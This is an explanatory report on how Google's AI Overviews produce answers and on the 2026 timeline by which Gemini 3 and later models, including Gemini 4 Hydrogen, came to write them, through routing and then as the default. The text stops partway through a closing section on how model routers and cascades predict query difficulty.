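# How Google moved AI Overviews from routed to default use of Gemini 3

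## How does Google produce an AI Overview?

An AI Overview is an answer that Google generates with a language model and shows, with links to web pages, above the usual list of results for some searches. Google introduced the feature in 2024, and it appears without the user asking for it. The model belongs to Google's Gemini family, and since late January 2026 it has been a Gemini 3 model, according to PPC Land's *alphabet advertising revenues climb 14 as gemini app reaches 750 million users*.

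Google keeps the code private, so outsiders have to work out the process from public accounts. The company has published explainers and a guide for website owners, and Nikola Todorovic, one of its engineering directors, described the system on a Google podcast in spring 2026. Google executives also testified about it in the U.S. antitrust case over the company's search monopoly, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) summarised that testimony in its ruling on remedies. These accounts agree on the main path from query to answer but give little detail about some of the steps.

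### One query, step by step

Google's current guide for website owners gives the example of someone searching for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

Google's software determines whether this search gets an AI Overview. Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, testified that one appears when Google thinks the information is of high quality and "a net add to the page". Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists the cases in which the company tries not to show one: highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, breaking news, and searches so uncommon or nonsensical that the web has little good material on them. A search about weeds in a lawn falls under none of these. Google does not publish the thresholds it uses for these decisions.

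Another Google witness testified that the decision whether to show an AI Overview depends partly on signals generated from the search results, so at least part of ordinary retrieval has to run before the decision. The model may also draft an answer before Google's software decides whether to show it, but this is an inference. Google requires "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and quality would be easier to judge from a draft. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) also reports seven searches where the page's code contained a hidden notice that an AI Overview was not available. Both facts are consistent with a system that sometimes starts an answer and abandons it, but neither proves that Google's system does this.

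The next step is retrieval. In Search Engine Journal's transcript of the podcast, Todorovic called an AI Overview "your normal search with perhaps a few fan outs". Query fan-out means splitting one question into several searches that run at the same time and feed one answer. For the lawn question, Google gives "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn" as possible extra searches. According to Todorovic, the old systems still find and rank the pages. It is unclear how often AI Overviews use fan-out, and some may well rely on a single search. Google's 2025 explainer describes the technique only for AI Mode, its separate conversational search interface, and an earlier version of Google's guide *AI features and your website* said only that both features "may use" it.

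It is also unclear whether AI Overviews retrieve pages through FastSearch or Google's ordinary ranking system. The District Court found that Google supplies its Gemini models with web results through FastSearch, which is quicker than full Search because it fetches fewer documents, at some loss of quality. That finding concerns Gemini models in general, and Todorovic's description suggests that AI Overviews use the ordinary ranking system. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same search, which they take as a sign of a selection mechanism distinct from Google's ranking algorithm. But fan-out alone could produce much the same pattern, since a page that ranks high for "best herbicides for lawns" may rank much lower for the original question.

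Google then passes text from the results to the model. According to Todorovic, this includes page titles, snippets (the short extracts under each link) and some additional context from the pages, though he did not specify how much. This is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes its answer using retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. Without grounding, a model has no information about events after its training data ends and is more likely to make up facts. Grounding reduces both problems but does not eliminate them.

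The model that receives the text is a customised version of Gemini, which works alongside Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Google has disclosed little about the customisation. For AI Mode, it has described training that rewards the model for statements the source material supports, and it seems a fair guess that the model in AI Overviews gets similar training. The customised model may differ from the model of the same name that Google rents to software developers, so test scores and prices for the rented model are only an approximate guide.

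Finally, Google displays the answer with links to pages that support it. All 7,583 AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one link, with a median of eight and a maximum of 32. Google says its models identify more supporting pages while generating the answer, but it has not disclosed how its software matches a particular link to a particular sentence. In May 2026, Google announced that it would show more links close to the text they support, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported.

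Any change to this process, including a new model, is supposed to pass the same test as other changes to Search. Engineers build an experimental version and run real queries through it and the live version. Human raters compare the two sets of results under published guidelines, and senior staff then decide whether to launch. Todorovic said a change can be sent back for repair even when its average score is better, if the results that got worse form a bad enough pattern.

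### Tokens, latency and the choice of model

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A model generates its answer one token at a time, each time predicting what is likely to come next given everything before it, so a longer answer takes more time and computing. Models built for reasoning also produce reasoning tokens, in which they work out an answer before writing the visible one. A searcher may never see these tokens, but generating them lengthens the wait and adds to Google's computing costs.

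Serving means running a trained model to answer users, as opposed to training it. The two jobs differ enough that Google now designs separate chips for them, as its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's developer conference in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). He said the serving chip emphasizes speed because Google has learned from long experience that "latency matters". Latency is the time between a user's query and the answer, or its first words. It needs to be low on a results page, where people are used to getting their links almost at once.

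Each Gemini generation comes in several versions, including Pro, which is larger, slower and more expensive, and Flash, which is smaller, faster and cheaper. "Gemini 3" could therefore mean either. Pro does not always outperform Flash when the two come from different generations. According to Pichai, Gemini 3.5 Flash outperformed the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks.

A router is the component that chooses which of several models handles each query. In November 2025, Google described a router under the name "automatic model selection" that would send the most challenging questions to Gemini 3 and leave simpler tasks to faster models. A default model is the one that answers unless a rule or a user's choice selects another, so a system can have a default and still route exceptions elsewhere. Google has not explained where in the process its router sits. Before retrieval, a router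 can use only the words of the query, whereas after retrieval it could also consider how good the pages are and whether they agree.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

People often confuse AI Overviews with AI Mode, partly because Google tends to announce changes to both at once. A user has to open AI Mode, from its own tab or by continuing from an AI Overview, and can then ask follow-up questions that build on earlier ones. Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment for paying subscribers and expanded it globally that October.

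AI Overviews and AI Mode share Google's search systems but use them differently. Todorovic described the AI Overview as a feature stamped on top of a normal search, and AI Mode as having new infrastructure and its own larger platform. AI Mode also responds with generated text to far more queries, and shows plain links when confidence is low. In 2025 Google said that AI Mode used more advanced models than AI Overviews, so the same query would probably bring up different answers and links. The earlier guide for website owners stated that the two "may use different models and techniques", but the current one omits that sentence.

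So a report that Google has put some model into AI Mode is not evidence that the same model writes AI Overviews. But the two products are getting harder to distinguish. In July, Pichai (2026) told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had brought them together into "one seamless Search experience". After the next quarter's results, the search consultant Marie Haynes (2026) went further in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describing AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search as becoming one product.

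### Users, searches and how often an AI Overview appears

Google said in March 2025 that more than a billion people used AI Overviews. By May 2026, Pichai reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode. These two figures should not be added together, because Google does not disclose how much the audiences overlap (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). A monthly count also includes each person once, however many AI Overviews they saw, so it is a poor guide to how many answers Google has to generate.

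Estimating how many AI Overviews Google shows requires the number of searches and the share of them that show one. The number of searches is fairly settled at about 5 trillion a year. *Google Search*, a safety assessment by the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, gives an estimate of 14 billion queries a day, or about 5.1 trillion a year.

The share of searches that show an AI Overview is much less certain. Xu and colleagues found one on 13.7% of 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026. Common Sense Media says AI-generated answers appear at the top of "most queries in the U.S." In machine-drafted notes, Search Engine Journal attributes a figure of about half to the marketing-software firm BrightEdge. The notes give no method and an editor had not yet checked them, so the BrightEdge figure is at best a starting point for further research.

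Most of the disagreement probably comes from what people count. The rate that Xu and colleagues measured swings widely with the kind of search:

| Searches in the sample | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All searches | 13.7% |
| All searches, repeats removed | 16.0% |
| Questions | 64.7% |
| Questions beginning with "how" | 84.3% |
| Searches not phrased as questions | 9.5% |
| Two words long | 3.4% |
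| Six words or longer | 58.1% |
| Sports | 9.8% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% |

Trending searches are an unusual mix, and in this sample just over half concerned sports and fewer than 8% were phrased as questions. If *q* is the proportion of questions in a sample, the rates in the table imply an overall share of 64.7% × *q* + 9.5% × (1 − *q*). This gives the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues observed when *q* is 7.6%, 37% when *q* is 50%, and one half when *q* is about 73%. A firm that tracks long, informational phrases could therefore report a share several times higher than theirs without either being wrong.

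The rate also changes over time. On 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II launch, it rose to 32.1% in the same sample, and Reid testified in 2025 that she expected the share to keep growing. Neither 13.7% nor one half can safely stand for all Google searches worldwide. At 5.1 trillion searches a year, the lower figure would mean roughly 700 billion AI Overviews and the higher one more than 2.5 trillion.

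## Who got Gemini 3 in AI Overviews, and when?

Google brought Gemini 3 to AI Overviews in two steps, both in January 2026. On 16 January it began sending complex questions in English to Gemini 3 Pro, but only for subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. On 27 January it made Gemini 3 the default model for everyone, and most users probably went straight to it from Gemini 2.5. Some press coverage puts the first step in November 2025, when Google launched Gemini 3, but the evidence for that date is weak.

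The table lists the main steps, including changes to AI Mode, because these account for much of the confusion about dates.

| Date | Product | Change | Users and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.0 for harder questions | United States |
| 20 May 2025 | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Custom version of Gemini 2.5 | United States |
| July 2025 | AI Overviews | Pichai names Gemini 2.5 as the current model | No limit stated |
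| 18 November 2025 | AI Mode | Gemini 3 Pro available from a menu | Pro and Ultra subscribers, United States |
| 26 November 2025 | AI Mode | Routing of the hardest questions to Gemini 3 Pro | Pro and Ultra subscribers, United States, according to the plan of 18 November |
| 1 December 2025 | AI Mode | Gemini 3 Pro available from a menu | Pro and Ultra subscribers, nearly 120 countries and territories, English |
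| 17 December 2025 | AI Mode | Gemini 3 Flash becomes the default | Everyone, globally |
| 16 January 2026 | AI Overviews | Routing of complex questions to Gemini 3 Pro | Pro and Ultra subscribers, globally, English |
| 27 January 2026 | AI Overviews | Gemini 3 becomes the default | Everyone, globally |

### The models before Gemini 3

Google was already testing Gemini 2.0 in AI Overviews in December 2024, according to *Official* (2025) by Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site. Google launched it there on 5 March 2025. The company said in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* that it was using Gemini 2.0 in the United States for harder questions, starting with coding, advanced maths and multimodal queries, which can combine text with images. In the same post, Google dropped the need to sign in and mentioned no subscription requirement. Since it listed particular kinds of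 question, an older model presumably still answered the others.

On 20 May, Google's *AI in Search* announced that the company was bringing a custom version of Gemini 2.5 to both AI Overviews and AI Mode in the United States, starting that week. The same day, Google expanded AI Overviews to more than 200 countries and territories and more than 40 languages. Its post about the expansion, *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories*, promised the new model only for the United States and did not say which model people elsewhere were getting.

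Between May and July, Google seems to have extended Gemini 2.5 in AI Overviews beyond the United States. In July remarks that Google (2025) published, Pichai told investors that "AI Overviews are now powered by Gemini 2.5", just after saying that the feature reached over 2 billion people a month across more than 200 countries and territories. He mentioned no exceptions, though he was summarising a quarter and may have left some out. At the end of October, Pichai (2025) named no newer model for AI Overviews and said that Gemini 3 was still to come. The evidence therefore best supports Gemini 2.5 as the model that Gemini 3 replaced.

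The New York Times gave a slightly different account. In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, the newspaper wrote that in October 2025 Google answered the most complex questions with "Gemini 2". The newspaper was contrasting this with Gemini 3, so it probably meant the whole Gemini 2 generation, including Gemini 2.5. If it meant Gemini 2.0, it contradicts what Pichai had told investors three months earlier, and Pichai was in a better position to know.

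The newspaper's reference to "the most complex questions" also suggests that Google may have been using more than one model at the time. Google's own wording supports this. In November 2025 it wrote of "enhancing" its automatic model selection with Gemini 3, which implies that some form of selection already existed. Two months later it described "continuing to use faster models for simpler tasks". Before Gemini 3, Google may therefore have been routing some questions to Gemini 2.5 and others to an unnamed model. Google has not said whether its custom Gemini 2.5 was closer to Pro or to Flash.

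### From announcement to routing

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into Search the same day, which it had never done with a new Gemini model. In Search, the model was at first available only in AI Mode, where American subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra could select "Thinking" from a menu to get answers from Gemini 3 Pro. Google promised that its router would start using Gemini 3 in both AI Mode and AI Overviews "in the coming weeks", also for American subscribers.

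The promise caused confusion within days. Jonathon Heard, who heads Google's work with the insurance industry, told an audience in London that Google would send very long and complex queries from ordinary search into AI Mode. Google then told the trade site Search Engine Land that Heard did not work on Search and had misdescribed the plan (*Google Search to route complex queries to Gemini 3*). Under the actual plan, users would stay on the same page. Heard's version would have left Gemini 3 with no role in AI Overviews.

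Google shipped the first part of the plan on 26 November. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, announced on X that routing to Gemini 3 Pro was live for the toughest questions in AI Mode. He originally wrote that it was also live in AI Overviews, but removed that about 30 minutes later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025).

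Google expanded Gemini 3 in AI Mode twice more in December. On 1 December, *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search* announced that subscribers in nearly 120 countries and territories could use Gemini 3 Pro in English. On 17 December, Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default model in AI Mode worldwide and let everyone in the United States select Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone with access to AI Mode could then use a Gemini 3 model without paying. Google mentioned no change to AI Overviews in either announcement.

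Google began routing some AI Overviews to Gemini 3 Pro in mid-January. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, wrote on X that "AI Overviews now tap into Gemini 3 Pro for complex topics." Neither Stein nor Google defined "complex". Stein added that the feature was live in English globally for Pro and Ultra subscribers, a broader release than the American one Google had promised in November.

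Stein made the announcement on Friday 16 January. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026), published on Monday 19 January, dates it to "late on Friday". It may already have been 17 January in time zones well ahead of the United States.

Other reports give the same order of events. Barry Schwartz, in *Some Google AI Overviews now use Gemini 3 Pro*, wrote that Gemini 3 Pro came to AI Mode in November, Gemini 3 Flash to AI Mode in December, and Gemini 3 Pro to AI Overviews only in January. The Decoder's *Google upgrades AI Overviews with Gemini 3 Pro for complex queries* likewise describes routing that already worked in AI Mode and was now expanding. These reports are not independent confirmation, because Schwartz also runs Search Engine Roundtable and all three articles rely on Stein's post for the January step. Still, Stein helps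 run the product and had no obvious reason to announce an old feature as new.

### The switch of 27 January

Eleven days later, Google announced in *Just ask anything* that it was making Gemini 3 "the new default model for AI Overviews globally". It no longer mentioned a subscription or the English language. Li (2026) reported the change the same day in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer*. On 4 February, Pichai told investors in *Q4 earnings call* that Google had upgraded AI Overviews to Gemini 3 "last week", which is consistent with the date of the announcement. Google did not say in the announcement whether the default was Pro or Flash.

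"Globally" means wherever Google offers AI Overviews. Thurrott's *Google's AI Overviews In Search Now Let Mobile Users Ask Follow-Up Questions* reports that France had neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode at the time. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Now Powered By Gemini 3* reports that the rollout began on 27 January and that availability might vary by market. Google gave no completion date, so some users may have kept the older model for a few more days. It would be safer to leave the last days of January out of any comparison of answers from before and after the switch.

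On the same day, Google also launched a direct link from AI Overviews to AI Mode on mobile devices. An AI Overview on a phone first shows only part of its text. Previously, users who expanded it and scrolled to the bottom found a shortcut labelled "Dive deeper in AI Mode", according to Li's *Google Search adding seamless transition from AI Overviews to AI Mode*. Under the new design, tapping "Show more" opens AI Mode's chat interface, where users can finish reading and ask a follow-up question with the context of the original answer preserved.

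Google had been testing this since at least October 2025, when Search Engine Roundtable spotted a test, and Stein announced a global test on mobile on 1 December (PPC Land, 2025). Google said its testing found that people prefer an experience that "flows naturally into a conversation", but it published no figures with the claim. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) objects that the new screen covers the ordinary results until the user closes it with a small X, and predicts fewer visits to other websites.

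The link also makes it harder to say who had used Gemini 3 and when. From 17 December, a person in the mobile test could read an AI Overview written by the older model, ask a follow-up question and get a reply from Gemini 3 Flash, because the reply came from AI Mode. The overview and the reply would have looked like one continuous answer to that person.

### Did routing begin in November?

Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* gives a different history. It reports that when Google introduced Gemini 3 in November, AI Overviews first used a router to send the model the most difficult questions. Google then extended Gemini 3 to everyone on 27 January by making it the default. By this account, the routed period lasted about two months.

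Engadget's January article is right that Google routed some queries to Gemini 3 before making it the default, but its date for the routing conflicts with Engadget's earlier reporting. In November, *Google's new Gemini 3 model arrives in AI Mode* said that Gemini 3 Pro would debut in AI Mode and that Google planned to introduce routing for both AI Mode and AI Overviews in the coming weeks. The January article seems to have reported this plan as something Google had already done. It also omits the restriction to paying subscribers, so a reader could easily conclude that anyone with a hard enough question had been getting Gemini 3 since the autumn.

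Fox's edited post is the best evidence in Engadget's favour, because he is a senior executive and for half an hour the post said that routing was live in AI Overviews. He may have made a mistake, perhaps by copying the wording of the 18 November announcement, which covered both products. Google may also have switched routing on in AI Overviews and then withdrawn it, or been running a test it did not want to announce. The edit alone doesn't show which of these happened. Stein's January post makes a mistake more likely, because it presented the feature as an "update" and compared it to what Google was already doing in AI Mode.

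Even if Engadget's date were correct, few users would have been affected. The November plan covered only Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, and the January release only those who searched in English. Google does not say how many people subscribe to Pro or Ultra, but in February Pichai counted over 325 million paid subscriptions across Google's consumer services, including YouTube Premium. Even if every one of these came with AI Pro or Ultra and belonged to a different person, they would amount to only about 16% of the 2 billion people who, by Google's count in July 2025, used AI Overviews each month. The true share must be far lower, and even subscribers got Gemini 3 Pro only for questions that Google's router classified as complex.

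For nearly everyone else, then, the change on 27 January replaced Gemini 2.5, or whatever mix of older models Google was using, with Gemini 3. So a test of AI Overviews run without a subscription in October and again in February compares the old system with the new default. It doesn't measure how well routing to Gemini 3 Pro worked.

The January date for routing could be overturned if Fox or Stein said the feature was already live in November, or if Google's internal launch records showed this. Those records might come out in court, as testimony about AI Overviews already has. A saved results page from December could also overturn the date if its code identified Gemini 3 as the model behind an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues collected their pages after the switch, too late to help. A change in the style or length of answers during December would be much weaker evidence. Pichai said Google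 made over 250 product launches within AI Mode and AI Overviews in the last quarter of 2025, and any of them might have altered the answers.

The conclusion that most users moved directly from the older system to the new default is harder to overturn. That would take evidence that Google was using Gemini 3 to write AI Overviews for large numbers of people without subscriptions before 27 January. Google may well have run small, unannounced tests on such users, since it tested Gemini 2.0 in AI Overviews for months before launching it, but those tests would not have reached most people.

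## Which Gemini 3 became the default, and did routing end?

The new default in AI Overviews was probably a customised version of Gemini 3 Flash, though Google's announcement of 27 January named only the Gemini 3 family. Routing probably did not end. Google was routing Search queries among several models in July 2026, and in November it was sending the hardest AI Overview questions to a new model. It is less clear whether paying subscribers kept their access to Gemini 3 Pro in AI Overviews after January.

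### Flash, Pro or a custom model

In late January, "Gemini 3" could mean either Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro, both of which Google was already using in Search. Li put the name in quotation marks when reporting the switch and added that AI Mode had received both models at the end of 2025. The name was clearer in November, when Google introduced Gemini 3 Pro as the first model in the family.

Some evidence suggests that the new default was Pro. Google kept using "Gemini 3" to mean Pro even after Flash came out. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Flash For Google AI Mode* (2025) quotes the December announcement, in which Google wrote that Flash offered "the incredible reasoning of our Gemini 3 model" at the speed people expect of Search. If Google was using the name the same way six weeks later, the new default was Pro. Google also promised "a best-in-class AI response", but that is advertising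 language and could describe either model.

The evidence for Flash is stronger, mainly because Google had restricted access to Pro. Eleven days earlier, it had opened Pro in AI Overviews only to subscribers searching in English, and only for complex questions. If Pro had become the default, everyone would have received more for free than paying subscribers had just been given, including Pro answers to the easy questions that Google had said it would leave to faster models. Google would also have had to generate roughly two to seven billion Pro answers a day if it shows between 700 billion and 2.5 trillion AI Overviews a year. It could have decided to do this, but it would surely have advertised the change, since it had named Pro when it brought the model to AI Mode in November and to AI Overviews in mid-January.

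AI Mode also suggests that the default is Flash. Google had made Flash the default in AI Mode in December, and in 2025 it had described AI Mode as the product with the more advanced models. It would be odd to give a larger default model to AI Overviews, which appear without being requested on a page where people expect immediate results.

It is harder to explain why Google left out the word "Flash". The company had promoted Flash by name in December, so it had no obvious reason to avoid the name in January. It may have preferred the shorter name. But Google customises the model in AI Overviews, so the default may not have matched any version on the price list. Google also makes Flash-Lite models, which are faster and cheaper than Flash, and could have built the default on a model of that size. Or "Gemini 3" may have covered more than one model, with a router choosing between them.

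This evidence makes it very unlikely that Pro wrote most AI Overviews after 27 January. There is perhaps a four in five chance that the default was built on Gemini 3 Flash, but the case is circumstantial. How closely the customised model resembled the public one is mostly guesswork. A statement from Stein or Reid naming the version would be stronger evidence than all of these arguments.

### Why "frontier model" may mislead

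People in the AI industry use "frontier model" loosely for one of the most capable models available at a given time. When writing about Search, Google has used the term for the larger of its models. In its November 2025 announcement, as Search Engine Roundtable quoted it, Google contrasted "this frontier model", meant for the most challenging questions, with "faster models for simpler tasks". Stein drew the same contrast in January, calling Gemini 3 Pro "our frontier model" in the post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced.

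If the default was Flash, it was one of the faster models in this contrast. Calling it a frontier model would suggest that Google had started giving everyone the model it had just reserved for subscribers' toughest questions. PPC Land's *Google's AI Overviews upgrade Gemini 3 powers smoother chat handoffs* (2026) gives this impression by saying the switch brought Google's "most advanced reasoning model" into AI Overviews. A reader might then look up test scores for Gemini 3 Pro and apply them to answers that probably didn't come from Pro.

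Google's marketing makes it easy to mistake Flash for Pro. The company described Gemini 3 Flash as "frontier intelligence built for speed", and its *A new era for AI Search* credited the next Flash model with "sustained frontier performance for agents and coding". These claims about a small model's performance may well be true, but Flash and Pro are still different models.

### Did the default replace the router?

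Engadget presented the default as the next stage after the router. Google's announcement did not mention routing, so the router may equally have stayed in place alongside the new default.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026), published the day after the switch, tentatively supports this reading. It describes Gemini 3 as the default "for most AI Overview responses" and says that routing to Pro "was/is live" for subscribers. The word "most" is the author's own, and "was/is" suggests that the author didn't know whether the subscriber feature was still available.

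Routing to Pro more likely than not continued for at least some time after 27 January, but this is unconfirmed. Google had launched the feature less than two weeks earlier, and subscribers were paying for a package that included it, so it would have been strange to withdraw it so soon. But Google may have found that the new default handled complex questions well enough and quietly stopped using Pro.

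The evidence for routing in general became much stronger in July, when Google added Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to Search. Rajan Patel of Google wrote that it would be "one of the models that Search queries get routed to, depending on the question", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). So by then Google was routing queries to small models as well as large ones, not just sending hard questions to a more capable model.

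Patel did not specify AI Overviews, and he praised the model for its grasp of conversational questions, which are more typical of AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable assumed at the time that AI Overviews would use Flash-Lite too. Its *August 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) states more firmly that Google had added the model to "some (not all) AI Overviews and AI Mode", but this claim may rest only on Patel's reply.

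The clearest confirmation of routing in AI Overviews came in November, when Stein said that Google was using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions. The simpler explanation is that Google never stopped routing, though it could have stopped in January and started again later in the year.

### The models in Search after January

Most of Google's announcements after January concerned AI Mode.

| Date in 2026 | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
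|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3 Flash is the default | Gemini 3 is the default, version unnamed |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash becomes the default for everyone | No model named |
| July | Google adds Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for some queries | Probably the same for some queries |
| 14 August | Subscribers can select Gemini 3.7 Flash, in English | Not mentioned |
| 2 September | Subscribers can select Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not mentioned |
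| 10 November | Ultra subscribers can select Gemini 4 Carbon | Not mentioned |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen becomes the default for everyone | Gemini 4 Hydrogen answers the hardest questions |
| By 16 November | Pro subscribers can also select Gemini 4 Carbon | Not mentioned |

In May, Google wrote that it was "upgrading Search with Gemini 3.5 Flash", but in the same sentence it limited the change to the default model in AI Mode. In the paragraph about AI Overviews, Google described only the link for follow-up questions. It may also have upgraded the model there without mentioning it.

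A model can also be available in Search without being the default. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026) quotes Stein saying that the model "has landed in Search", but only subscribers could use it, and they had to select it.

The new options that summer were all Flash models. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) contrasts these releases with the lack of a new flagship. Subscribers who wanted Google's newest model in AI Mode therefore chose a newer Flash, whereas in November 2025 they had chosen Pro.

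### Flash or Flash-Lite in August?

By August, outsiders disagreed about which model most people got in AI Mode. According to PPC Land's *AI Mode*, Search Engine Journal had reported Gemini 3.5 Flash as the global default since May. But search consultants who tested the model menu in August, including Glenn Gabe, said the default for most users was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google's documentation did not name a default.

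Google's May announcement shows that Search Engine Journal was right about May, but Google may have changed the default afterwards without announcing it. PPC Land complains that Google can replace the model that writes its answers with only an employee's social media post as notice, so an unannounced change is easy to imagine.

Both descriptions could also have been accurate. In January, Li described a menu in AI Mode that offered a choice between "Default" and "Thinking". If "Default" used a router, Flash-Lite could have answered most everyday questions while Flash answered the harder ones. Patel's July remark about routing fits this explanation well. However, if the menu listed Flash-Lite as the default in August, an unannounced change is more likely.

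Users who got Flash-Lite did not necessarily get worse answers than in the winter. Google reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat the older Gemini 3 Flash by 54.2% to 49.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and by 74.0% to 65.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. Neither test measures how well a model summarises web pages, so the scores are only weak evidence about search answers.

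Similar disputes will be harder to settle in future because Google has removed the model's name from the AI Mode header, as *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in mid-November.

### Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the remaining AI Overviews

Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and brought it to Search the same day. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks and for agentic workflows, in which a model carries out several steps on its own. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced that the Search rollout was global, and *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) says it covered all users and every language that AI Mode supports.

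Sood did not mention AI Overviews, so a reader could conclude that the change affected only AI Mode. Stein was more specific in a statement that The Verge carried and *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* (Owen, 2026) relays. He said that Hydrogen was the new default in AI Mode and was "being used for your hardest questions in AI Overviews". *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports the same division. "Hardest" could describe a tiny share of questions or a fairly large one.

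*Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes posts in which Fox called the change a "massive upgrade" and Stein called it the biggest model upgrade to Search yet. That may be fair for AI Mode, where the default changed for everyone. But in AI Overviews, any question that the router did not classify as among the hardest may have gone to the same model as before.

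The arrangement also differs from the one in January, when Google sent hard questions in AI Overviews to its larger model, and only for subscribers. In November it sent them to a fast model, and Stein mentioned no subscription. Google reserved Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls "our new frontier model in Search", for paying users who select it in AI Mode. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that even Ultra subscribers, whose plan starts at $100 a month in the United States, have daily limits on its use. These limits make it a little more plausible that Google also held back its larger model in January.

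Hydrogen is one of the faster models, but Google says it scores higher than Gemini 4 Argon, another of the company's frontier models, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests. Owen takes this claim from TechCrunch. Google got that score with Hydrogen's "high" thinking level, one of four settings for how much work the model does before answering. Hydrogen may well use a lower setting in Search.

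Hydrogen's effect on AI Overviews is also hard to measure. Southern notes that Google launched Hydrogen two days into a core update, a broad change to how Google ranks web pages. AI Overviews draw on ranked pages, so an answer that changed in mid-November may have changed because the model received different sources.

It is unclear which model writes the AI Overviews that Hydrogen does not. Gemini 3 appears to be the last default Google announced for them, but it would be surprising if Google had kept it for ten months while replacing the default in AI Mode twice. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is the most likely replacement, because Google was already routing some Search queries to it in July, and reserving Hydrogen for hard questions makes little sense unless a cheaper or faster model can answer the easy ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash or a custom model with no public name would also fit, and Google may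 be using several models at once.

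## When is a router better than a single default model?

A router works best when only a small share of queries needs the large model, the large model does much better on those queries, and software can identify them in advance. A single default is better when a new small model nearly matches the old large one, or when hard queries are difficult to recognise. Google has not published how its router works, but researchers have built and tested many routers since 2023, and OpenAI has described the one it added to ChatGPT in 2025.

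### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any answer exists, and the user gets whatever that model writes. A cascade sends every query to a small model first. Software then scores the small model's answer and, if the score is too low, passes the query to a larger model, which answers it from scratch.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade built from commercial language models. One of its tasks was to decide what a financial headline implied about the price of gold. GPT-J, a small and cheap model, answered first, and a separate scoring model rated the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the system kept the answer. Otherwise it sent the headline to another model, J1-L, and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. Only the remaining headlines went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and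 was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right.

A good scoring step can improve accuracy as well as save money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) illustrates this with two models that are each right half the time. Choosing between them at random gives 50% accuracy. But if a perfect checker keeps the first model's correct answers and sends the remaining questions to the second model, the pair can reach 75%. Real checkers are much less reliable. For example, software that reads invoices can confirm that the date is in a valid format and the total is a number, but both can still be wrong.

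A cascade runs both models on every escalated query. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that the savings shrink when the small model often fails, because each failure triggers a full run of the large one. Even so, a two-model cascade costs less than using the large model for everything as long as the share of answers the checker accepts is greater than the small model's cost divided by the large model's. If the large model costs eight times as much, the checker needs to accept just over one answer in eight.

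Time is a bigger problem on a results page, because when a query escalates, the user waits for the small model, the check and then the large model. A router adds only the time it takes to choose a model. This is a good reason for Google to prefer a router, and its descriptions of sending questions to a model also sound more like routing. But if Google drafts some AI Overviews before deciding whether to show them, it could use the same drafts to decide which queries to escalate, though there is no evidence that it does.

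### How a router predicts difficulty

To train a router, developers usually collect a large set of queries and have both models answer them. They judge which answer to each query was better using people's votes, a list of correct answers or another language model. Then they train a small model to predict, from the query alone, which model will answer better.

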